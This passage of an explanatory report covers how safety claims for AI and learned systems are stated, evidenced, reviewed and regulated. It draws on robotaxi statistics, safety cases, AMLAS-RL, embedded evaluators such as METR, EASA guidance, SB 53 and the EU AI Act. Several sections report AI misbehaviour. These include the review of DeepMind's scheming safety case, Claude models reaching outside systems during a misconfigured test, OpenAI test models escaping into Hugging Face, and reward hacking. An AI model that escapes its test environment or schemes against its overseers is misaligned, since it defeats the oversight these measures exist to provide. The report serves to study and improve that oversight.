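Evidence from use avoids some of these problems because the conditions are real. Robotaxis are the best-known example. They combine several kinds of machine learning with maps and conventional software, so they are not purely reinforcement-learning systems, but the statistics work the same way.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a rate no higher than that with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles.

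Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly RAND's figure, but RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies, whoever is at fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. With even one death over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate covers all American roads and Waymo drives mainly in cities.

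#### Injuries

Injuries are common enough to give a much clearer answer. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance variation in a count of 185 would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%, so any serious error would have to come from the estimate for human drivers.

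An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the result. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The advantage varied widely, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though on a small sample. The average over the four cities studied is therefore a poor forecast of the crash rate in a new city.

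The reductions also vary with severity. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, or about 3 instead of 58. The reduction differs enough between minor and serious crashes that we should be cautious about predicting deaths from injuries.

#### Freeways and recalls

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in California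 once that year.

These incidents are consistent with the injury figures. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, and Auto Service World reports that the Institute's study left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in an injury count anyway. A regulator who waited for injuries would have learned about the hazard only after someone was hurt.

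The incidents also illustrate two of the statistical problems. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, so three entries into one closure are not three independent events. The problem came back after Waymo took corrective steps in response to similar incidents in May, so an update meant to fix a fault needs new evidence that it worked.

By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026). Each change to the cars makes the older miles less relevant. In an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that RAND's calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A fleet that takes years to collect 275 million miles will rarely meet that assumption.

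### Testing without a causal theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that safety tests for other products work because a causal theory connects the test to later use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres per hour will also protect them at 30, because physics implies a smaller force. Deep learning has no such theory, so they conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

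Their example is a chatbot in a children's toy. The test contains six requests, and every dangerous one happens to include the word "help". A model could pass by refusing any request with that word, then explain how to build a bomb when a child asks without using it. They propose that regulators require human oversight wherever a malfunction would be too dangerous, however well the model scores.

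The example is a good argument against small, hand-written tests, but it doesn't support the claim about tests of any size. Suppose that 10% of real requests are dangerous and don't contain "help". Only about one in 38,000 random samples of 100 real requests would include none of them. The rule of three requires independent trials from the conditions of use, but no theory of how the model works. Doctors likewise prescribed lithium for decades based on trials, without a settled explanation of how it worked.

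In reply to a similar point, Stanovsky and colleagues say that developers keep modifying models until they pass, which makes passing by luck more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of passing an unsafe policy, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 different unsafe policies will pass. Developers can solve this problem by testing the final version once on fresh data, or by requiring more evidence for each additional attempt.

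The objection is much stronger when conditions change. An engineer can use physics to extend crash test results to speeds that nobody tested, but a policy that works in two kinds of building may fail in a third that seems to lie between them. Random sampling also doesn't help against people who search for harmful prompts, because they choose requests that are rare in ordinary use.

This matters less for a delivery robot than for a general chatbot. Engineers can still use physics to calculate some of the robot's behavior, such as its braking distance, and the operator can restrict it to the kinds of building where it was tested. The chatbot has neither advantage, since its users can type anything and keep finding new uses for it. A measured failure rate is therefore reasonable evidence about the robot's next 10,000 deliveries in the same buildings, but much weaker evidence about what the chatbot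 will do next year.

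## How developers should state and support a safety claim

A hospital that reads "collision rate below 0.03%" can't tell which software the developer tested, where, or what counted as a collision. A usable safety claim has nine parts. The table fills them in for the delivery robot, with invented details.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Policy 3.2 with braking monitor 1.4 and the weight on speed fixed at 0.60 |
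| Property | The robot does not touch a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second |
| Operating conditions | Dry corridors in three named hospital buildings |
| Probability and confidence | At most 3 such contacts per 10,000 deliveries, with 95% confidence |
| Type of evidence | 10,000 test deliveries, drawn at random from ordinary orders, with no such contact |
| Assumptions | Deliveries fail independently, and the mix of quiet and crowded routes stays the same |
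| Exclusions | Wet floors, lifts and deliberate interference |
| Who checked it | An outside laboratory that chose the deliveries and kept the logs |
| What would withdraw it | Any such contact, any software update, or use in another building |

The version has to include everything that affects the system's behaviour. A policy with a braking monitor is a different system from the policy alone, and a language-model agent's version includes its instructions, tools and permissions.

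A safety claim needs both a probability and a confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe these as how safe a system is and how sure the assessors are of that. Claims about AI often include neither. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that developers tend to make yes-or-no claims, such as that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", even though they often can't be certain.

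The operator has to check that the claim's assumptions still hold, such as an unchanged mix of routes, and keep the robot out of excluded conditions, such as wet floors.

Developers can use arithmetic to help set the conditions for withdrawing a claim. If the robot has one such contact in its next 5,000 deliveries, the combined record is one in 15,000. The upper limit then rises from 3 to 3.2 per 10,000, and the developer can no longer support the original claim.

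### Four statements that people confuse

"We saw no failure" covers only past observations. It can be true of a robot that made only ten deliveries, or of one that damaged a fire door where no sensor could record it. "It passed this test" means the system met a pass mark, which someone should have set before the test. "It will rarely fail in use" is a prediction, so it also needs evidence that the test resembled real use and that the system has not changed since. "It cannot fail" needs a proof or a physical reason, and holds only under stated assumptions.

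Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, which reports what a test found, from the useful claim that people want to draw from it. In one of their examples, the measured claim is that a demanding form of software testing found no errors, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a theory of the test method. For the robot, sampling theory can fill this role if the test deliveries were a random sample of ordinary ones.

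A physical reason can support a claim that something cannot happen better than any number of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. They consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is improbable. Similarly, a robot whose motor can't drive it faster than 0.3 metres per second can't break the speed limit on a level floor, whatever policy it follows.

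### Rewriting common overclaims

The rewrites below use invented numbers, but each relies on a kind of result that developers can obtain.

| Overclaim | Supportable statement | Missing fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "Training converges to the best policy." | "The convergence theorem covers tables of values, and our policy is a neural network. Five training runs gave average returns between 6.1 and 6.6 in our simulator. We don't know the best possible return." | Whether the theorem covers this system, and what training achieved |
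| "The safety constraint is guaranteed." | "In 1,000 simulated runs of version 3.2, the average cost was 22, against a limit of 25. The cost was above 25 in 12% of runs." | That the limit applies to an average, and how often single runs exceed it |
| "The policy is formally verified." | "For every distance reading from 0 to 0.9 metres, we proved that version 3.2 chooses to turn. The proof does not cover sensor errors or what happens after the turn." | The property and the set of inputs |
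| "No failures in 10,000 tests." | "Version 3.2 made 10,000 independent deliveries in these buildings without a collision. With 95% confidence, its collision rate under the same conditions is at most 3 in 10,000." | How high the true rate could be, and where the limit applies |
| "The model balances helpfulness and safety." | "On 2,000 ordinary requests, raters judged 84% of answers helpful and 0.6% harmful. We chose this version over one that scored 88% and 1.5%." | The results on each objective, and the trade-off the developer chose |

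The last overclaim is the least informative, because a developer could make it about any model trained on both objectives, even one that gives safety almost no weight. Sometimes a developer can't complete the rewrite. For example, if nobody recorded the cost of individual runs, the developer has to measure it before making any claim about them.

### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective might be the robot's limit of 3 contacts in 10,000 deliveries. The argument breaks this into smaller claims that together imply it:

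- The test deliveries were a fair sample of ordinary ones.
- The test equipment would have recorded every contact.
- The hospital's robots run the version that the laboratory tested.

Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as the sampling records, a trial of the contact sensor and a check of the installed software. If developers didn't link each test result to a claim, readers would have to guess why the results support the objective.

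Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing down specific doubts, which they call defeaters, and attaching each to the claim it threatens. For example, a reviewer might suspect that the laboratory avoided visiting hours. The developer can refute this with the delivery times, narrow the claim to exclude visiting hours, or openly accept the remaining risk. Keeping the doubt on file helps later reviewers who have the same worry.

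Some safety objectives are far too strict to verify by testing alone. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate from experience would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. They instead sketch an argument that the system lacks the abilities needed to cause one, so the case depends on their list of necessary abilities being right.

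### AMLAS-RL on a wheeled vehicle

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It was originally for supervised learning, where a dataset contains the right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step.

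Stage 1 sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide on at most 10% of missions.

Stage 2 turns these into requirements for the learned component. For an image classifier, that could mean an error rate per image. Here the requirements stay the same, because the policy controls the whole vehicle and its actions are safe or unsafe mainly as part of a sequence. The team also notes which requirements conflict with reaching the goal quickly, because the reward will have to trade them off against speed.

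Stage 3 replaces the dataset with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it. Since the simulator now produces the data, the team has to check that the simulator's physics is accurate, that its sensors match the real ones and that it covers the conditions of use. Imrie and colleagues skip the hardest of these checks by assuming that their simulator models the vehicle perfectly.

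In stage 4, the developers design the reward, record it in a log and train the policy. Here the vehicle earns points for getting closer to the goal and is meant to lose 0.1 points per step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Stage 5 is independent verification, which must use measures other than the reward to detect reward hacking. The verification team ran 500 random trials and 250 that started near the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model from 5,000 further trials and analysed it with a model checker.

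| | Required | Internal test | Random trials | Starts near obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. These failures illustrate why the verification team should be independent, since the policy had seemed ready in the developers' own random tests.

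Stage 6 would test the policy as part of the whole delivery system. Engineers would record the sequence of states before each failure and look for unusual behavior, such as always driving in reverse, which might damage the goods. The example vehicle did not reach this stage, and Imrie and colleagues leave testing on a physical robot to future work.

They accept the random tests too readily, though. The internal test had only 1,000 trials, so its 60.2% success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points and doesn't show that the true rate is at least 60%. If the true rate were 60.4%, showing with 95% confidence that it is at least 60% would take about 40,000 trials. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the reported test result is only an average. An average of 16 steps could mean that one mission in five spends 60 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spend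 5.

The paper also contains errors that an outside reviewer should catch. Its formulas for the model checker swap the codes for reaching the goal and colliding, so as written they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. Its reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 points for crashing. The results suggest that the program itself used the correct signs and codes.

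### Reward Reports

AMLAS-RL requires developers to log the reward function, but a deployed system and its surroundings keep changing. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that developers revise for as long as the system is in use. Its six sections cover system details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance.

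Developers should list which objectives the reward includes, which they only monitor, and how they chose the scale of each reward term. They should also describe known cases of reward hacking in similar systems. Finally, they should state how far ahead the system plans and which effects they have left out.

The report also covers three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the policy's reaction to what it observes, as when the robot slows down for a person. Behaviour feedback changes the policy itself, for example when developers retrain it on data from use. Exogenous feedback occurs when the system changes its surroundings. If nurses order more small deliveries because the robot is quick, the corridors may become more crowded than they were in the tests.

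Developers revise the report on a schedule and whenever a predefined trigger occurs, such as a safety metric crossing its threshold or an affected group using an agreed right to demand an audit. They record what they changed and why in a changelog.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 (with help from its designers), the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. The examples show that the format suits very different systems, but they don't show that a company has kept such a report up to date for years or that doing so prevents harm.

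*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an assurance exercise, shows why developers should record the weight of each reward term. The agent is rewarded for three things: keeping aircraft apart, keeping them near their planned routes and avoiding unnecessary instructions. It has run only in simulation, and the exercise concerns a hypothetical trial in which it advises a human controller. If the reward gave too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent would consistently make the wrong decision in that situation. Explanations of its individual decisions might not reveal why, so auditors would need to see the reasons for the weights.

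### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the research behind these cases takes the term from older industries without adopting enough of their practices.

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that this research concentrates on testing a finished model before release. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They also criticise a published case that uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why those results are enough. They warn of "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision the company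 has already made.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed examples of such gaps. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case did not define severe harm or explain what behaviour would make the case invalid. It also did not make clear whether the system included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Of the nine parts, the property, version, operating conditions and grounds for withdrawal were incomplete.

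The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither involved stealth. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at 1 billion dollars. Knight Capital's loss was below that, but losses from the CrowdStrike outage exceeded it in the UK alone. Both incidents were accidents, so they are better evidence that ordinary oversight can fail than that a scheming model would succeed.

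Supporters have several answers, some of which predate the criticism. Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument makes mistakes easier to find. Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case supports this. They praise the case as unusually explicit, and they could challenge its premises because DeepMind had published them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a later example that fills the gap about stealth by examining each route to harm and adding controls.

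The criticism that safety cases cover only deployment fits some work better than the whole field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a safety case that changes during development and helps engineers decide what to train a model to refuse. AISI has also presented some of its cases as sketches for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. This explains why they lack some detail, but a case supporting a real release decision would still need that detail.

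Feakins and colleagues have not yet shown that their alternative works better. Their example covers development, deployment and monitoring, but has placeholders such as "X%" instead of results. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases in any industry, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The criticism of vague scope is the most useful for now, because developers can fix this problem without waiting for new research.

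### Judging a safety claim by Grice's maxims

Even a sound safety case can mislead if its summary leaves out what the reader needs. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, regard safety claims as fallible knowledge, which people can be justified in believing but which may turn out to be false. They propose judging how well people communicate such claims by four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice set out for cooperative conversation:

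- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The claim "No failures in 10,000 tests" may be true and still break the maxim of quantity, because it omits the test conditions. If the buyer asked about crowded wards and the tests took place at night, the claim also breaks the maxim of relation. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) combines quantity and quality into the rule that a speaker's confidence should be in proportion to the evidence.

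Kaas and Habli illustrate the maxims with invented conversations about an AI system that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. In one, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure the prediction will be right. The clinician replies that there are always risks, that the system only assists, and that its predictions are consistent with clinical judgement, then expresses confidence that this one will be correct. Kaas and Habli consider this reply sufficient, but it seems to fail their own test, because the patient asked about reliability and did not learn how often the system is wrong.

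They also call an exchange good if it efficiently persuades the listener of a true and justified claim. Persuasion is a risky measure because an overclaim may persuade people more efficiently than an accurate statement. They report no experiments, so the maxims are best used as a checklist for editing.

### Whether careful wording confuses people

Developers may worry that a claim with nine parts will confuse the public or make a reasonably safe system sound dangerous. Research on other subjects suggests that stating uncertainty in numbers does little harm to trust. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, that tested reactions to uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers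 described the uncertainty only in words.

Readers also interpret words for probability differently. Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people often misread these words in reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel used "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but many readers took it to mean much less. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their readings closer to the intended meaning. A developer who calls collisions "very unlikely" should therefore also give the rate.

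Readers can also misunderstand a number if they don't know what it refers to. In 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The forecast means that it rains on about three in ten days with such conditions. Similarly, "a 0.03% risk" could mean per step, per delivery or per year, while "3 in 10,000 deliveries" specifies the unit.

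None of these studies tested claims about AI safety, to which people may react differently. They still give developers a reason to cut technical detail before numbers or conditions when shortening a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators write a short "sentencing statement" for users, with the full case available behind it. For the hospital staff, it could leave out the sampling formula and read: "In dry corridors in these three buildings, we are 95% confident that the robot will touch someone at more than 0.3 metres per second in at most 3 of 10,000 deliveries. Do not use it on wet floors or in lifts. Stop using it and call us if it hits anyone."

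## What assessors and regulators can check and should report

A safety claim should come with the name of whoever checked it and a description of what the check involved. A hospital that buys the delivery robot needs to know whether an outside laboratory chose the test deliveries and kept the logs itself, or only read the developer's summary and found it reasonable.

### What an assessor needs to see

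An assessor who gets only a finished policy and its test scores will miss many common faults. The table lists what would reveal them.

| What to see | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every reward term, weight, limit and discount factor | A sensor that registers arrivals without a parcel, or a late harm that counts for almost nothing |
| A log of changes during training | A dropped penalty, or 19 failed versions before the one that passed |
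| The test set-up as it actually ran | Test buildings that the policy had already trained in |
| All failures, including discarded runs and incidents in use | Collisions that the developer set aside as invalid tests |
| The installed version, with its instructions, tools and permissions | A difference between the system tested and the system sold |

A written description of a test is a poor substitute for its logs. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) describes how Anthropic's test instructions told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the machines, which were online, so an assessor who had read only the instructions would have wrongly reported that the test was isolated. Three models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found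 them in late July.

The timing of tests also matters. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version could not have caught this. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of a model.

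Even full access is of limited use if the developer has not claimed anything specific. An assessor can verify a claim such as "our monitoring covers every agent that runs inside the company", but not one as vague as "we take safety seriously". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which would at least force companies to write some down.

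### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

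EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

METR published several reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, under quite different terms:

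| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, on Claude Opus 5.5 | Mainly 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| October 20, on misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| November 5, on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact it, and did so heavily |
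| November 5, on the risks from automated research | Public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, plus other non-public data | Could redact it |

All of these are independent reviews by METR, so the organisation's name alone gives a reader little idea of how deep each review went. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), describes itself at the start as relatively lightweight. In the September summary, METR (2026) states that it did not check compliance with Anthropic's own policy thresholds or test whether the model had any particular alignment properties. Without that statement, a buyer could easily take "METR evaluated this model" to mean that METR had found it safe.

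#### What the redactions left

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't weigh it themselves. This matters more than usual because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

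The same assessment shows what assessors can learn from access to private material. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Saying only that the speed-up is less than 2 doesn't distinguish 1.97 from 1.2.

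In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reporting these findings separately is useful because a single verdict of "acceptable" would have hidden the disagreement.

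#### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

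METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't delay a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Evaluators should also disclose any payment they receive, including payment in kind. METR did its September evaluation under an unpaid agreement, but it states that Anthropic and other companies have provided it with access and tokens, meaning use of their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years, and that Accenture is the largest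 user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. No common standard defines what evaluators inside a company may see or must report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. It would start with the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment.

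### What aviation regulators ask of a learned system

Aviation has an official standard of proof, which AI companies lack. Under European guidance for large aircraft, manufacturers should show that the probability of a failure that could destroy the aircraft is around one in a billion or less per flight hour. By the rule of three, confirming this from experience would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 820 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed and checked the system and traced each requirement to the code.

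That approach needs adapting for a neural network, because no line of code corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on this in a series of concept papers. In Issue 02 (2024), which covers supervised learning, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the training data are complete and representative of those conditions, and that the trained model performs well on data not used in training.

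The guidance does not fit reinforcement learning well because, as with AMLAS-RL, there is no fixed dataset to check. An applicant would presumably have to provide evidence about the simulator and the reward instead. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning for the first time. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be far away or absent. If nobody is present to take over, the applicant can't count on a pilot to correct a bad action.

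Applicants can't yet rely on Issue 03 as settled guidance. The consultation closed on August 12, 2026, and in early December EASA still listed the document as a proposal. Even the final version will be guidance, not law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the agency's plan for binding rules and formal guidance, is based on Issue 02. A manufacturer that wants to certify a reinforcement-learning policy now would need to agree on much of the method with the agency case by case.

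### What general AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion dollars in damage, in one incident. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

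The law also forbids the developers it covers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or its management. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Because of that exception, the record behind a statement matters as much as the statement. A developer that called a risk very low after careful tests may have a defence even if the tests prove wrong, while one that ran no tests will struggle to show its claim was reasonable. SB 53 also sensibly lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, provided they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

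*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The trust is more developed than the verification so far. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and the report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for assessment. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. (The report discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another at the office that receives California's incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI.)

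The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power to inspect models directly. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation covering the training method, the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For a model trained with reinforcement learning, that should include the reward. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can ask for access to the model, including source code, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a provider that supplies misleading information in response to a request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

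| Rules | Who must state what | Who may check | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation certification | The applicant shows that the system meets its safety requirements | EASA, before use | Numerical targets for failures, plus evidence about the design process |
| SB 53 | Large developers publish a risk framework and test summaries | State offices; the attorney general enforces | No required failure rate; statements must not mislead |
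| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers document the model, and for the most capable ones also its tests and risks | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | State-of-the-art methods, but no required failure rate |

The voluntary code that most directly guides compliance sets out when providers must disclose something, but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this leaves the most important judgements to the companies. In one of Martino Lena's examples, from tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could carry out dangerous tasks, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was capable but unwilling.

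Such a choice can have a large effect. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails at 20. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 60% if the evaluator leaves them out and 30% if they count as failures. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one for measuring danger, and the company disclosed it. But a regulator who compares two companies' scores without knowing their rules would be comparing different things. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator publish a list of the points where such choices arise, and that every provider state its choice at each.

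In the United Kingdom, a House of Commons committee considered the independent verification of safety claims in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*. Such committees can recommend rules but can't impose them, so the report does not require developers to prove anything.

### When a safety statement becomes a legal claim

Consumer law also covers safety statements, and it applies to far more products than SB 53 does. A claim that a chatbot is suitable for children can deceive parents even though it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

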